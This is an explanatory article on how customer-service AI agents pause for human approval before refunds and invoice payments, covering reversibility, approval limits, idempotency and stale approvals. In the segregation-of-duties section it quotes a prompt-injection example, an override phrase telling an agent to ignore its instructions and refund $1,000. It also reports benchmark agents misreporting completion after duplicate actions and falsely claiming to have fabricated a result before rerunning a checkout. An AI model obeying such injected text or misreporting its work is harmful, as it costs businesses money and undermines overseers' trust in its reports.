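# Human approval in customer-service agents that handle returns and invoices across company systems

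## What happens between a return request and a refund?

Customer-service agents are AI systems, usually running on large language models, that plan the steps a customer's request needs and carry them out in a company's software. An agent reads the customer's message, looks up records, applies the company's rules and prepares a refund, a credit or an invoice for payment. Many companies let the agent do this work alone but require an employee, the reviewer, to approve or refuse the result before money moves. The point where the agent waits for this decision is called an approval checkpoint.

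An ordinary return shows where the pause for human approval fits. Twenty days ago, a customer bought a pair of headphones for $240 from a shop that accepts returns within 30 days. Nothing is wrong with the headphones, but she writes to the shop asking to return them.

### From the ticket to the refund

The customer's message goes to the helpdesk, the system that turns each request into a numbered ticket. The agent reads the ticket and works out that she wants a return rather than, say, a repair. It looks her up in the customer database by her email address, then finds the purchase in order management, where the company records what it sold and when it shipped.

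The policy check covers both the delivery date and the type of sale. Most return windows run for 30 or 60 days from delivery, according to Manifestly's *Return Merchandise Authorization Checklist*, a template for retail staff, and clearance and final-sale goods are usually excluded. The headphones reached the customer some time after she bought them, so they are comfortably inside the window, though they may not qualify if she bought them on clearance. Manifestly puts this check before anyone promises the customer anything. Owen, in *How to Handle Multi-System Workflows with AI in Customer Service*, adds two lookups: the original transaction in the payments system and any earlier disputes on the account. Owen writes for a vendor of such agents, but a representative (a human customer-service worker) would check much the same systems.

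The agent opens a return authorisation, a numbered record of the item the customer is sending back and the amount the company will credit for it. In Oracle's *Customer Returns Process*, written for users of its business software, staff approve this authorisation, confirm that the item has arrived, log a credit memo (an accounting entry for what the company owes the customer) and only then pay the refund. Because approval comes before the item arrives, whoever approves the return also approves the later credit, on condition that the goods arrive.

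After staff receive and inspect the headphones, a person or a system calculates the refund. A shop may deduct a restocking fee and the cost of return shipping from the price, and Shopify's *Processing and managing returns* includes both in the calculation. This shop charges neither, so the billing system shows a refund of $240. The agent issues the refund through the payments system, tells the customer and closes the ticket.

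Some of these steps are read actions, which only look up information. The others are write actions, which change a record, move money or send a message.

| Step | System | Action | If it was a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the ticket | Helpdesk | Read | Nothing to undo |
| Identify the customer | Customer database | Read | Nothing to undo |
| Find the order | Order management | Read | Nothing to undo |
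| Check the policy | Order management, written policy | Read | Nothing to undo |
| Authorise the return | Order management | Write | Staff close the authorisation; cheap until the customer posts the parcel |
| Calculate the refund | Billing | Read | Nothing to undo until someone records the credit |
| Record the credit memo | Billing | Write | An opposite entry cancels it, at the price of some staff time |
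| Issue the refund | Payments | Write | A short chance to cancel, or none; after that the company must ask for the money back |
| Reply to the customer | Helpdesk, email | Write | Nobody can unsend it; a second message can only correct it |

### What the company can take back

A read action changes nothing, but a mistake in it can still lead to a wrong refund. If the customer owns two pairs of headphones and the agent picks the wrong order, the refund will be wrong even if every later step is correct. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's technology and media regulator, lists this spread of one error through later steps among the main risks of agents. Read access also exposes personal data.

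A mistaken refund is hard to recover. According to *Refund and cancel payments*, the documentation of the large payment processor Stripe, a refund can go only to the payment method the customer used, and the refunds on a purchase can never add up to more than the original charge. For the headphones, that limits a mistake to $240, paid to a known customer. Staff can cancel some card refunds for a short period, but only by hand in Stripe's web dashboard, not through the programming interface that software uses to issue them. When cancellation is no longer possible, the remedy in Stripe's *Canceling a refund* is to create a new charge for the same amount, which in practice means asking the customer to pay $240 again, and she may not agree. According to PayPal's *Common questions about issuing refunds and troubleshooting tips*, nobody can cancel a refund after sending it. Even a correct refund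 costs the shop money, because Stripe keeps the processing fee from the original sale.

The harm from a wrong reply is harder to measure. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which can be rescheduled, with one that emails people outside the organisation. If a customer reads a message promising her $240, a later correction can't undo her having read it. Issuing a refund can also send a message, because Stripe emails the customer about it if the company has turned that setting on and stored her details.

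Wrongly refusing a return can also cost the shop money. If the agent misreads the delivery date and turns down a valid return, the customer can dispute the charge with her bank. If the bank sides with her, it takes the money back from the shop. This is called a chargeback, and Stanford University warns its departments that one may cost them the sale amount and additional fees. Refusals therefore deserve a check as much as approvals do, even though no money moves when the agent refuses.

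The refund and the reply are therefore the usual places to pause for human approval. Every earlier step either changes nothing or changes a record that staff can correct fairly easily, and by then the agent has gathered the order, delivery date, rule and amount that a reviewer needs to see. IMDA lists sending communications and making payments as examples of irreversible actions that should have a checkpoint. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* includes large refunds and payments among the actions that call for human oversight, at least until the company has more confidence in the agent.

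Auditors have an older version of this argument. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal spending and sets the rules federal agencies follow to guard against error and fraud. Its *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) tells managers to consider preventive controls, which act before something goes wrong, ahead of detective controls, which find the problem afterwards. A detective control depends on the correction that follows it, and a refund is easy to correct for only a very short time. Someone who reviews yesterday's refunds this morning may well spot the mistaken $240, but by then the shop will probably have to ask the customer to return it.

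Pausing for approval delays the refund, though perhaps less than one would expect. Stripe estimates that a customer sees a refund on her statement about 5 to 10 business days after the company issues it (some banks are faster), so an hour in a reviewer's queue hardly changes when the money arrives. She will notice a slow reply much sooner, which makes it tempting to send the reply before the review. That would defeat the purpose of the review, because the reviewer has little left to decide once the agent has told her that the refund is on its way.

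### Checkpoint, handoff and supervision

Handoffs and supervision also involve a person, and they are easy to confuse with an approval checkpoint. At a checkpoint, the agent prepares the $240 refund, shows it to a reviewer and waits. If the reviewer approves, the agent issues the refund and writes to the customer. In a handoff, a representative takes over the whole case and finishes it. Under supervision, a person watches the agent work and can step in, but the agent doesn't need permission to issue the refund.

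Checkpoints, supervision and handoffs are easiest to tell apart by what happens when the responsible person is away. The refund waits at a checkpoint but goes out under supervision, and after a handoff the ticket stays in the representative's queue. A checkpoint that let the refund through after an hour without a response would be a slow form of supervision. IMDA recommends that systems deny an action by default when the people who should approve it are unreachable.

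The reasons for using them differ as well. OpenAI gives two main triggers for bringing in a person. One is repeated failure, for example when the agent still can't tell what the customer wants after several attempts. An approval button is no help there, because the agent has nothing worth approving, and the case needs a handoff. The other trigger is a high-risk action. Here the agent may be perfectly able to finish the case, and the company simply doesn't want it to do so on its own authority. (OpenAI also uses "handoff" for a one-way transfer from one AI agent to another. In customer service the word more often means a transfer to a person.)

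*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents into levels by the role left to the user. The agent consults an approver only when it is stuck or needs sign-off on a consequential action. A collaborator shares the work and can take it over at any time. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. A person supervising a customer-service agent falls somewhere between collaborator and observer, since they do none of the work but can take over a case. The paper treats the level as a design decision separate from the agent's capability, so even a very capable agent may have to ask before every refund.

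The scheme needs one adjustment for returns. It defines the user as whoever makes the request, which here is the customer returning the headphones, and she can't approve a payment from the shop's account. When the agent asks whether it should refund $240 to the card she paid with and she says yes, her answer is customer confirmation, which shows that the agent has understood her. Company authorisation is the shop's own permission to pay. It comes from a rule the shop has set or from a reviewer, and an agent can easily have it without customer confirmation, or the reverse.

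### Limits older than AI

Companies limited what their staff could refund or pay long before software agents did this work. In the United States, a 1982 law requires the head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to issue standards for such controls in federal agencies. GAO keeps these standards in line with COSO's *Internal Control – Integrated Framework*, which was developed outside government.

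The simplest restriction is an approval limit, which sets what an employee may settle alone. Under the University of Michigan's *Return Refund Policy* (2023), every refund needs approval from someone with "refund approval authority." AccountingTools' *Accounts receivable controls* recommends that a manager approve credit memos, but says accounting staff should be free to write off tiny balances themselves. GAO suggests approval from several levels of management for riskier transactions.

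Whether a refund needs approval can depend on when it is issued as well as its amount. Stanford University requires staff to get a supervisor's approval for card credits issued 61 to 180 days after a sale. These are stand-alone credits, which need no link to an earlier purchase, so the usual check against the original charge presumably doesn't apply. Stanford's payments office turns on the permission for each such credit and turns it off afterwards. Refunding the $240 headphones is much safer because they are 20 days old and tied to a known order. Approval thresholds for agents continue this practice by setting levels above which an agent needs a reviewer.

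Segregation of duties is the rule that whoever prepares a payment may not also approve it, and accountants extend it to neighbouring tasks. An accounting textbook on O'Reilly's platform assigns different people to authorise returns, record them and receive the goods. In the headphones example, a clerk who controlled every step could invent a return, confirm that the box had arrived and send $240 to a friend. AccountingTools describes another theft, in which an employee pockets a customer's incoming payment and hides the missing money with a credit memo. When the duties are split, either theft requires an accomplice. GAO acknowledges that the rule cannot stop employees from colluding.

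Both restrictions also apply to agents. As a rule of thumb, IMDA advises that people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have. If a representative may refund up to $100, an agent acting for her should not be able to refund $240.

An agent that handles the whole refund process finds the order, calculates the amount, records the credit and pays it. It therefore combines most of the duties that the University of Edinburgh's *Segregation of Duties* says no one person should combine. Having a reviewer approve the refund separates the duties again. Where an organisation can't separate them, Edinburgh requires a detailed supervisory review to compensate. A company that lets its agent pay small refunds without approval would need something similar.

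Having a second person check a refund before payment helps guard against dishonest customers as well as dishonest employees. An agent has no personal motive to issue a fraudulent refund, but a customer may have one, and the customer writes part of what the agent reads. OpenAI's guide gives the example of a message telling the agent to ignore its previous instructions and refund $1,000 to the sender's account.

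Handling a supplier's invoice involves similar steps: reading the document, looking up the matching order, and making a payment that one party prepares and another approves.

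## How does an agent carry one case across several systems?

An agent works through a return or an invoice by repeating a short loop. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of how such systems are built, describes this loop. The agent reads the current state of the case and retrieves any relevant stored information. The language model proposes one action, such as looking up an order. A separate check tests the proposal, for instance by checking whether the order number has the right format and whether the agent may use that tool. The action then runs, the agent adds the result to its record of the case, and the loop starts again.

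In the case of the $240 headphones, the model reads the customer's message and looks up her record in the customer database. If the record lists two orders, the model opens the one with the headphones. If the search finds nothing, the model may ask her for an order number. Because nobody scripted this sequence, the agent can handle cases its builders didn't foresee, but two runs of the same case may take different routes. An approval checkpoint fits after the model proposes the refund and before any system pays it.

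### Browser, programming interface or fixed flow

An agent can use a company's systems through a browser, reading pages, clicking and typing as a person would. It can also call a programming interface, the set of commands that a system offers to other software. Or it can start a fixed flow, a sequence of steps that an administrator has built and tested.

Through a browser, an agent can use almost any system, including old or in-house software that offers no programming interface. But according to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), what a click does depends on the window layout, the timing, which field is active and other things the screen may not show. A command to refund $240 on a particular charge is not ambiguous in this way. The paper recommends using the screen only where no suitable command exists.

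*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of agent on 729 tasks across ServiceNow (IT service requests), GitLab (software development) and ERPNext (general business administration). One used a browser, another used a catalogue of ready-made tools that each wrapped one or a few commands, and the third wrote its own calls to the programming interface. The table gives the range of results across the four language models tested.

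| Access | Tasks completed | Average model cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | 69–80% | $0.43–$3.97 |
| Catalogue of ready-made tools | 33–39% | $0.11–$0.58 |
| Direct calls to the programming interface | 73–79% | $0.09–$1.22 |

Agents using the tool catalogues did badly mostly because they lacked the right tools. One agent, asked to order an iPad, found the item but had no tool for ordering it, so it opened a support ticket instead. Agents with 83 narrow tools on ServiceNow completed fewer than a fifth of the tasks, while agents with seven general-purpose tools on ERPNext completed more than half. A company may still prefer the narrow catalogue for refunds, since an agent with no tool for large refunds can't issue one.

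Direct calls to a system can fail without returning an error. When an agent using direct calls tried to act on behalf of another user, ServiceNow returned a success code but nothing changed, because the feature depended on data held in the browser. The browser agent completed the same task in two clicks.

Agents are now about as accurate working through a browser as through direct calls. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026) tested the same model on the same tasks through a screen and through commands, and the scores differed by at most four points. Commands still cost less. Bechard and colleagues all worked for ServiceNow, and most of their tasks were simple and involved a single system, so the success rates are probably too high to expect for a refund that crosses four systems.

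Fixed flows trade flexibility for consistency. In the agent flows of Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, the same input always produces the same output. For refunds, Microsoft suggests that the agent decide whether a refund is warranted, then call a flow that checks the business rules, reverses the payment and sends the confirmation. The model can't skip the rule check, because the flow runs it every time. But a flow stops when it meets an input its builder didn't anticipate, and the rule check won't catch an agent's choice of the wrong order if that order also qualifies. Since this flow both refunds the customer and sends the confirmation, any human approval has to come before the payment step.

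For a stable and repetitive task, fixed automation can be more accurate, faster and cheaper than an agent. In *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026) had a browser script and a browser agent fetch medical reports for the same 69 patients from a laboratory's web portal, twice, a week apart. The script was right in 98.9% of its decisions and the agent in 96.5%. The script took 16 seconds per patient and cost 3 cents per report, while the agent took 207 seconds and cost 19 cents. The agent ran on a small, cheap model. The portal's layout stayed the same throughout, so the script didn't face the kind of change that usually breaks scripts.

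Some companies let the agent operate the screen only when its next action is likely to be correct. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) describes a deployed system in which a second model scores each proposed action. If the score is below a set threshold, the representative does the step and the agent continues from the resulting screen. In a test with about 15,000 customers per group, the system cut representatives' active time by 39% without lowering support quality.

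### DeepL Agent's refund chain

DeepL, a company best known for machine translation, sells an agent that works through the browser. Techzine's *DeepL develops autonomous AI agent for business processes* reported, while the product was in beta testing, that it uses virtual versions of a keyboard, mouse and browser. DeepL describes how it handles a refund for a software subscription, where there is no parcel to wait for:

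1. The agent opens the support platform and takes the details from the ticket.
2. It logs in to the account system, often an internal tool with no programming interface, and finds the customer's subscription.
3. It looks up the plan and the relevant dates in the billing system.
4. It compares them with the company's written refund policy.
5. It goes back to the billing system, starts the cancellation and calculates the refund.
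6. If the company has set up a pause, it shows a person a summary and waits for approval.
7. It processes the refund, returns to the support platform and drafts a reply, with a screenshot for review before sending.

This describes the design but gives no evidence of how often the chain succeeds. The pause here is a setting that the customer company controls, whereas DeepL's *Scale your customer service ops, not your headcount* presents approval as normal, with the agent preparing the transaction and a person approving it. DeepL's *Scale customer satisfaction, not your workload* also puts approval before any action. A company that wants a reviewer for every refund should therefore check that the pause is on.

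When the agent pauses for approval also matters. In the list above, the agent starts the cancellation before anyone approves the refund. If the cancellation takes effect at once and the reviewer then refuses the refund, the customer loses her subscription and receives no money. Pausing before the cancellation would avoid this.

For busy queues, DeepL Agent can start sub-agents, copies that work on separate tickets in parallel. This saves time but risks duplicate refunds. A customer who writes by email and again by chat may have two tickets, and two sub-agents could each look up the same purchase, find no refund and prepare one. Stripe's cap on refunds would block a second full refund of the headphones, but not two partial refunds of $50.

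### When the systems fall out of step

Records in different company systems often conflict. The helpdesk may show a delivery date inside the 30-day return window while order management shows one outside it. For each kind of fact, the company needs to name a system of record, the system whose entry counts as official. Without that instruction, the model may use the helpdesk's date in one case and order management's in the next.

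A chain can also stop halfway. Suppose the agent records the $240 credit memo in billing and the payments system then rejects the refund. Billing now shows a credit that never reached the customer. A single database can prevent this by making a group of changes succeed or fail together. *AtomicFaaS* (2026) explains that this is impossible across systems with different owners, so the usual remedy is compensation, a new action that reverses the effect of the old one. In this case, the agent would add an opposite entry in billing to cancel the credit memo.

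Compensation is weaker than a true undo because other systems can read the credit memo and act on it before the opposite entry arrives. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that the reversal can also fail, for example because of a missing permission. This is another reason to leave the refund and the reply until last, since they are the hardest steps to take back.

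The most expensive failure is a duplicate payment, which can happen when the agent sends a payment, gets no answer, and sends it again. *RetryBench* (2026) lists three possibilities for the unanswered request: it may have failed before it ran, may still be running, or may have finished but not yet appeared in the records. Resending it is right only in the first case.

The standard protection against paying twice is an idempotency key, a label that identifies one intended payment. If the payments system receives the same key again, it returns the first result instead of making another payment. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent's identity, the action's type and contents, and the approximate time, and attaches the same key to every attempt at that action.

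*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how often agents repeat an action by mistake. Nine recent models worked in six simulated services, including billing, email and tickets, while the test software injected faults. When an action had succeeded and only the confirmation was lost, the six strongest models checked the records before retrying and repeated the action in 0.5% of trials. When the original request was still on its way, the same models repeated the action in 56% of trials, because they checked the records, found nothing and tried again before the first request arrived.

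Li proves that better models can't fully solve this. Until a delayed request takes effect, the agent can't distinguish it from a failed one, because in both cases it sees a timeout followed by an empty record. An agent that always completes the task after a failed request must at some point resend it. It will therefore also resend a request that is only delayed, and the action will happen twice. Waiting longer helps only if the longest possible delay is known. With simulated delays of up to two hours, agents that waited an hour before checking still repeated the action in 16% of trials.

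Offering idempotency keys on every action cut repeats from 28% to 4%. No retry caused a repeat when agents reused the original key on a late request. The remaining repeats came from first attempts sent without a key and from a few agents that made up a new key for the retry.

These rates overstate the danger for refunds. Li's simulated billing service accepted keys for charges and ignored repeated refunds, so the repeated actions were mostly emails, posts, tickets and the like. Payments can be repeated when the system doesn't accept keys or doesn't require them. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) found a checkout protocol that requires a key through one interface but makes it optional through another, where a repeated request can duplicate the payment and the order. An agent that clicks a "Pay" button in a browser usually can't attach a key. The risk is greater for supplier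 invoices than for refunds, because invoices have no original charge to cap the total.

Human approval doesn't prevent a double payment, since the reviewer approves before the request goes out and the repeat happens afterwards. The agent's report won't reveal it either. In 90% of the trials with a repeated action, the agent said it had completed the task.

### How small errors add up

Even when every system responds, a case succeeds only if every step is right. *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows* (2026) models the reliability of a chain as the product of the reliabilities of its steps. If a refund takes eight steps and the agent gets each right 98% of the time, about 15 refunds in 100 would contain a mistake (1 − 0.98⁸ ≈ 0.15). For 98% of refunds to be free of mistakes, the agent would have to get each step right about 99.75% of the time.

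The calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that nobody corrects a mistake. An agent that notices it has opened the wrong order and goes back will do better. Practitioners still seem to take the problem seriously. *Compiled AI* (2026) cites a 2025 survey by Pan and colleagues in which 68% of 306 practitioners limited their agents to ten steps or fewer before a person intervenes.

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) measures whole chains directly. Its authors work at Salesforce, which sells customer-management software. The benchmark has 555 tasks in nine business areas, and a language model plays the customer. Each task has its own list of checks, which may cover the agent's actions, their details and order, the final records, the reply and anything the agent was forbidden to do. The agent passes a task only if it passes every check.

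The sixteen systems completed between 64% and 84% of the tasks. Customer support was the hardest area, with an average of 56% and a best score of 68%. Current agents can probably do better, because the test used a low reasoning setting and left out GPT-6 Astra, which Li had tested a month earlier. The top system was also inconsistent, averaging 85.5% over three runs but completing only 78.2% of the tasks all three times.

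When agents failed tasks with prohibitions, it was usually because they left out or did incorrectly something they were supposed to do. They avoided everything forbidden in 91% of these trials but met all the requirements in only 67%.

Many of the mistakes were hidden behind a polite, plausible reply. Grading only the reply would have overstated success by about 11 percentage points for the four systems that Banerjee and colleagues examined this way. In one trial, the agent took a $15.50 payment, awarded 155 loyalty points and correctly told the customer so. When she pressed for details that the tools hadn't returned, the agent claimed that it had made up the earlier result and reran the entire checkout, leaving her with two transactions and 310 points. The trial passed the checks on the reply, the actions and their order, and failed only the check on the final balance.

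Testing an agent one reply at a time misses such failures for a similar reason. In *When Better Turns Do Not Make Better Agents*, Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on customer-support conversations. Training raised the models' average success from 28.5% to 47.7% when they were given a correct history and had to produce the next reply or action. In a second test, each model had to continue from its own earlier outputs. The best model completed 8 of the 77 workflows that required tools, and two models completed none.

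The difference arises because the turn-by-turn test corrects the history before every decision, so an early mistake can't affect later steps. The completion rates are weak evidence about current products, because the models were far smaller than those in CRM-Agent-Bench and the test rejected any tool call that didn't match the reference exactly, even a valid alternative.

One way to contain early mistakes is to have software, rather than the model, control the order of steps. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) introduced JourneyBench, a benchmark of 703 simulated support conversations in online retail, loans and telecommunications. It compared an agent given the whole procedure in one long prompt with an agent given one step at a time by an orchestrator. The orchestrator was ordinary software that read each result and selected the next step and the tools allowed for it. A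 conversation scored zero if the agent missed, added or reordered any tool call. Otherwise, the score was the share of details the agent got right.

With GPT-4o, now an old model, the single-prompt and step-by-step agents both scored 0.87 when everything went smoothly. When a tool failed partway, the single-prompt agent fell to 0.51, often because it carried on with steps that depended on the failed one, while the step-by-step agent, which uses an orchestrator, stayed at 0.86. When the customer left out required information, the single-prompt agent scored 0.31 and the step-by-step agent scored 0.53. The authors work for Observe.AI, which runs step-by-step agents for its clients, and a newer model might need less help. But the orchestrator also keeps the current step of the case outside the model, which is useful when an agent has to stop for an hour and wait for a reviewer.

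## How does an agent pause for approval and resume?

An agent doesn't have to keep running while it waits for approval. Its software can save the case, send a request to a reviewer and shut the agent down until an answer arrives. Suppose the shop has received and inspected the $240 headphones, and its rules require approval for the refund. The pause then has five steps:

1. The agent proposes a refund of $240 on the original charge.
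2. The software stops the proposal before it reaches the payments system. It saves the exact refund along with the state of the case, including the order, the inspection result and the steps the agent has already taken.
3. A reviewer receives a request that shows the refund and the reasons for it.
4. The agent waits, up to a time limit.
5. The case continues along one of four branches. If the reviewer approves, the agent issues the refund and writes to the customer. If the reviewer refuses, the agent cancels the credit memo and explains the refusal. The reviewer may instead take over the case, or the time limit may pass without an answer.

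Toolkits for building agents follow this pattern closely. In OpenAI's example, an agent tries to cancel a customer's order. The run stops and, according to OpenAI's *Results and state*, returns the pending actions and a saved snapshot instead of a final answer. The company's application collects the decision and passes the snapshot back. LangChain's toolkit gives each saved case an identifier. If the application supplies a new identifier by mistake, the agent starts an empty case with no record of the earlier request.

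### Surviving a crash

The saved case has to be in permanent storage. If it exists only in the agent's memory, a restart during the wait erases it. *Graph-Based Agentic AI with LangGraph* (2026) points out that the workflow then can't finish the case because it has nothing to load.

A durable workflow also logs each step as it finishes. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes workflows that can wait for months without a running agent. In Cloudflare's design for agents that write their own code, the code runs again from the start after approval, but the software takes the results of finished calls from the log instead of repeating them. An agent built this way wouldn't record the credit memo for the headphones twice.

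DBOS's *Reliable Customer Service Agent*, a demonstration from a company that makes durable-workflow software, applies the idea to refunds. The agent immediately refunds purchases of up to $1,000. For larger purchases, it emails a reviewer links to approve or reject the refund and waits up to a week. Users can press a button to crash the system, and after it restarts, the agent resumes the pending refund. DBOS promises that the workflow will never refund a customer twice, but the demonstration's "refund" only changes a status in a database. With a real payment, the system could crash after sending the money but before logging it, so the agent would still need an idempotency key to prevent a second refund.

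### Fin's approval step

Fin is a customer-service agent from Intercom, a helpdesk software company. Companies give Fin procedures, which are written steps for handling one kind of request. They can add a step named "Loop in teammate / agent" wherever they want Fin to stop. Perrott's *Human in the Loop approvals for Fin Procedures* explains to Intercom's customers how to set this up.

The company writes the question the reviewer will see, such as "Can I refund this customer $240?" Below the question, Fin displays any data that earlier steps fetched from other systems, so the company has to have the procedure look up the delivery date and the inspection result before the pause. The company also defines at least one field for the reviewer to fill in. For a refund, the fields could be a true/false field called "Approved" and a text field for the reason.

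After the pause, the procedure needs one step that reads the reviewer's answer and another that branches on it. Fin continues with the refund if "Approved" is true and sends the customer an explanation if it is false. Without the first step, Fin can't use the answer later in the procedure.

Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, tested publicly shared workflows for n8n, a tool that links business software, running each once with an approval and once with a rejection. Of the 59 workflows they could compare, four carried out the action after a rejection. Three of these never checked the answer, and one sent a reply to a customer. The fourth took the correct branch but wrote "Approved" in the record. The sample contained only public workflows with approval paths that were easy to interpret, so the rate in companies' own systems may be quite different.

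An answer can also go missing. Fin has a related step that waits for a message from another company system, such as one where staff approve refunds. Perrott warns in *Using the Wait for Webhook tool in Fin Procedures* that if a field's name doesn't match exactly, its value stays empty and no error appears. The safest rule is to pay only when the answer is exactly "true", so that an empty field never leads to a payment.

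A reviewer who doesn't want to answer can take over the conversation, which turns the checkpoint into a handoff.

### Who answers

The reviewer does not have to work in customer support. Fin's *Procedures* (2026) gives the example of a finance manager who approves a refund from Slack. The Slack message contains the question, the customer's details, recent messages and the data Fin has fetched, so the manager can decide without opening the helpdesk.

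A company can send the same approval request to Slack, the helpdesk inbox and its own software at once. The first answer counts, and Intercom's *Human-in-the-loop approvals via API* explains that the system rejects any later one. This prevents conflicting decisions on one refund, but a representative's quick approval takes effect even if the finance manager was still writing a refusal. If the manager's judgement matters, only the manager should get the request. Cloudflare shows another arrangement, in which an action needs approval from several different people.

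Software can answer the "human" step in place of a person. Intercom suggests connecting the step to an internal tool that applies business rules and answers automatically, and Fin can also send the question to another AI agent. When software answers through the programming interface, Intercom records the response under the name of the employee whose access token the software uses, so a person's name in the log is weak evidence that they looked at the refund. Intercom recommends a separate service account for companies that want a consistent identity, which would also make automatic answers easier to spot. The standalone version of Fin, which sends requests only to the company's own software, has no reports on individual decisions, so the company must keep its own log.

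### When nobody answers

Intercom won't let a procedure with this step go live until the company has set a time limit and written a message for the customer. If the limit passes, Fin sends the message, leaves the conversation and hands the case to a team, a person or another workflow. Whoever receives the case still has to approve or refuse the $240.

Other designs respond differently when no one answers. The DBOS demonstration marks the refund as rejected after a week, just as it would after a refusal. Cloudflare's sample code for expenses sends a reminder after four hours, escalates to a manager after 24 hours, and lets the request expire after seven days.

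All of these leave the money where it is, as IMDA recommends when approvers are unreachable. For returns, Fin's handoff seems better than an automatic rejection. The customer with the headphones has a valid claim, and if the shop rejects it because a reviewer was on holiday, she may well dispute the charge with her bank.

### Paying exactly what the reviewer approved

After approval, the software can either carry out the saved refund or send the approval to the model and have it write the refund again. Writing it again may change the amount or the order, and the shop would then pay a refund that nobody approved.

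Pan and Hou (2026), in *Agent-First Tool APIs*, describe a business system that stores a snapshot when an action needs approval. The snapshot contains the tool's name, its inputs, the records it refers to and the assessed risk. Once the action is approved, the system loads the snapshot and continues from the same point, which Pan and Hou say rules out any "parameter drift". They ran the design in a live system with 85 tools, 20 of which required approval, but they didn't test this claim.

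Deng and colleagues tested what happens when the model has to write the action after the decision. They gave three models 100 simulated retail cases each, once with an approval and once with a rejection. The models never carried out a rejected action, but they left seven of the 300 approved ones unfinished. One model cancelled the first of two orders and then asked again about the second, which already had approval. Another time, it confused the address on an order with the one in the customer's profile. Not finishing was arguably reasonable in some of the seven cases, such as when a model asked again to confirm an exchange because the price was different.

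Saving the action doesn't guarantee that it will run. When Deng and colleagues tested CrewAI, a toolkit for building agents, it stored every approval but left 336 of 672 approved actions undone after the pause because it no longer treated those steps as pending. A repair to its bookkeeping fixed all of them. In Google's toolkit, one of two approved cancellations disappeared whenever both approvals came back in a single reply, but not when they came in separate replies. The tests targeted situations likely to cause trouble, so they don't show how often companies lose approved work. A reviewer who approves two refunds together could see both marked as approved while one customer gets nothing. The shop should confirm each refund in the payments system before telling the customer that the money is on its way.

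Reviewers may also want to change a refund. Suppose the inspection found a scratch and the reviewer wants to pay $200 instead of $240. If she types this into a text field, the agent has to turn her comment into a new refund, which she never sees. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes saving the original action, the reviewer's change and the resulting action together, and allowing only the resulting action to run. The approval record also identifies the evidence she saw and the version of the policy that applied. If anything alters the refund after she approves it, the record no longer matches and the payment doesn't go out. The idempotency key for any retry comes from the same record. Bindschaedler and colleagues tried the design on past records of code reviews, translations and writing suggestions, but they haven't shown how it performs with live payments.

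### What the wait costs the customer

While Fin waits for a reviewer, it doesn't answer the customer, even if she asks whether the refund has gone through. Her message doesn't extend the time limit either. A customer who has asked twice and heard nothing for two hours will surely notice the pause, although Intercom describes it as invisible to customers. In the guide to the related waiting step, Perrott advises telling the customer what is happening before the pause begins. For the headphones, the message could tell her that a colleague is checking the refund and that she will get an answer by the end of the day.

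The wait can be much longer than the time limit because companies may stop the timer outside office hours. With a two-hour limit, a request that reaches the reviewer on Friday evening may not expire until late Monday morning, and Fin stays silent all weekend.

Much of this delay may be missing from the company's service figures. Many support teams have targets for how quickly staff must respond, and Intercom can exclude the time a conversation spends with Fin. Under Intercom's recommended settings, a conversation waiting for approval still counts as Fin's, so the clock starts only if a person takes over or the time limit passes. Intercom also suppresses the automatic actions it usually takes when staff don't respond. A refund request could wait four hours for a reviewer and then return to Fin without adding to the measured response time. To find out how long approvals keep customers waiting,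 a company has to measure the time from request to decision separately.

An agent can stay responsive while it waits for approval. In the system that Pan and Hou describe, the agent receives a reference number for the pending approval and can go on to other tasks or tell the user about the delay. When the reviewer decides, a message to the agent restarts the paused task. The DBOS agent also runs its refund process in the background, so the customer can keep chatting or come back days later.

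A customer who keeps chatting while a refund awaits approval can request the same refund again. The refund tool in the DBOS demonstration marks a large order as "pending refund" but doesn't check for that status before starting another review. Unless the model uses the status to avoid calling the tool again, the reviewer gets a second email about the same purchase. A shop that used this code with real payments would need to add the check.

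### When the case changes during the wait

An approval that was right when the reviewer gave it can be wrong by the time the agent acts on it. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) calls this a stale approval. Refunds are prone to this because whether a refund is allowed can depend on the customer's recent refunds and on whether the company has already repaid the order.

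Deng and colleagues reproduced the problem with simulated bank transfers in Agno, another agent toolkit. The user approved a transfer on condition that a minimum balance remained. Another payment then reduced the balance, and the agent made the transfer anyway in all four trials with each model. In a second test, the user withdrew the approved transfer and asked for a different one. The old transfer went out before the agent had processed the new message, again in all four trials. Similarly, if a customer writes during the pause to ask for an exchange instead, the approved action could still go ahead before the agent processes her message.

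The agent can check the case again just before paying, but a check that reacts to every change is too strict. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared several kinds of check on simulated infrastructure tasks such as deleting files and granting access. They changed the data after the agent read it but before it acted. A check that stopped the action after any change anywhere blocked all the harmless cases, and one that looked for a new version of the relevant record blocked 80% of them. A check of only the conditions that made the action safe blocked none. It also stopped every harmful action covered by those conditions, but it missed all five dangers that nobody had included in them.

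For the headphones, the shop could write its conditions so that changes during the wait have these results:

| Change during the wait | What the agent should do after approval |
|---|---|
| A representative refunds $50 by phone | Stop and request approval for the remaining $190 |
| The customer disputes the charge with her bank | Stop and hand over the case, since the shop could lose the money twice |
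| The customer asks for an exchange instead | Stop and prepare the exchange |
| The customer updates her phone number | Pay |
| The 30-day return window closes | Pay, because she asked in time |
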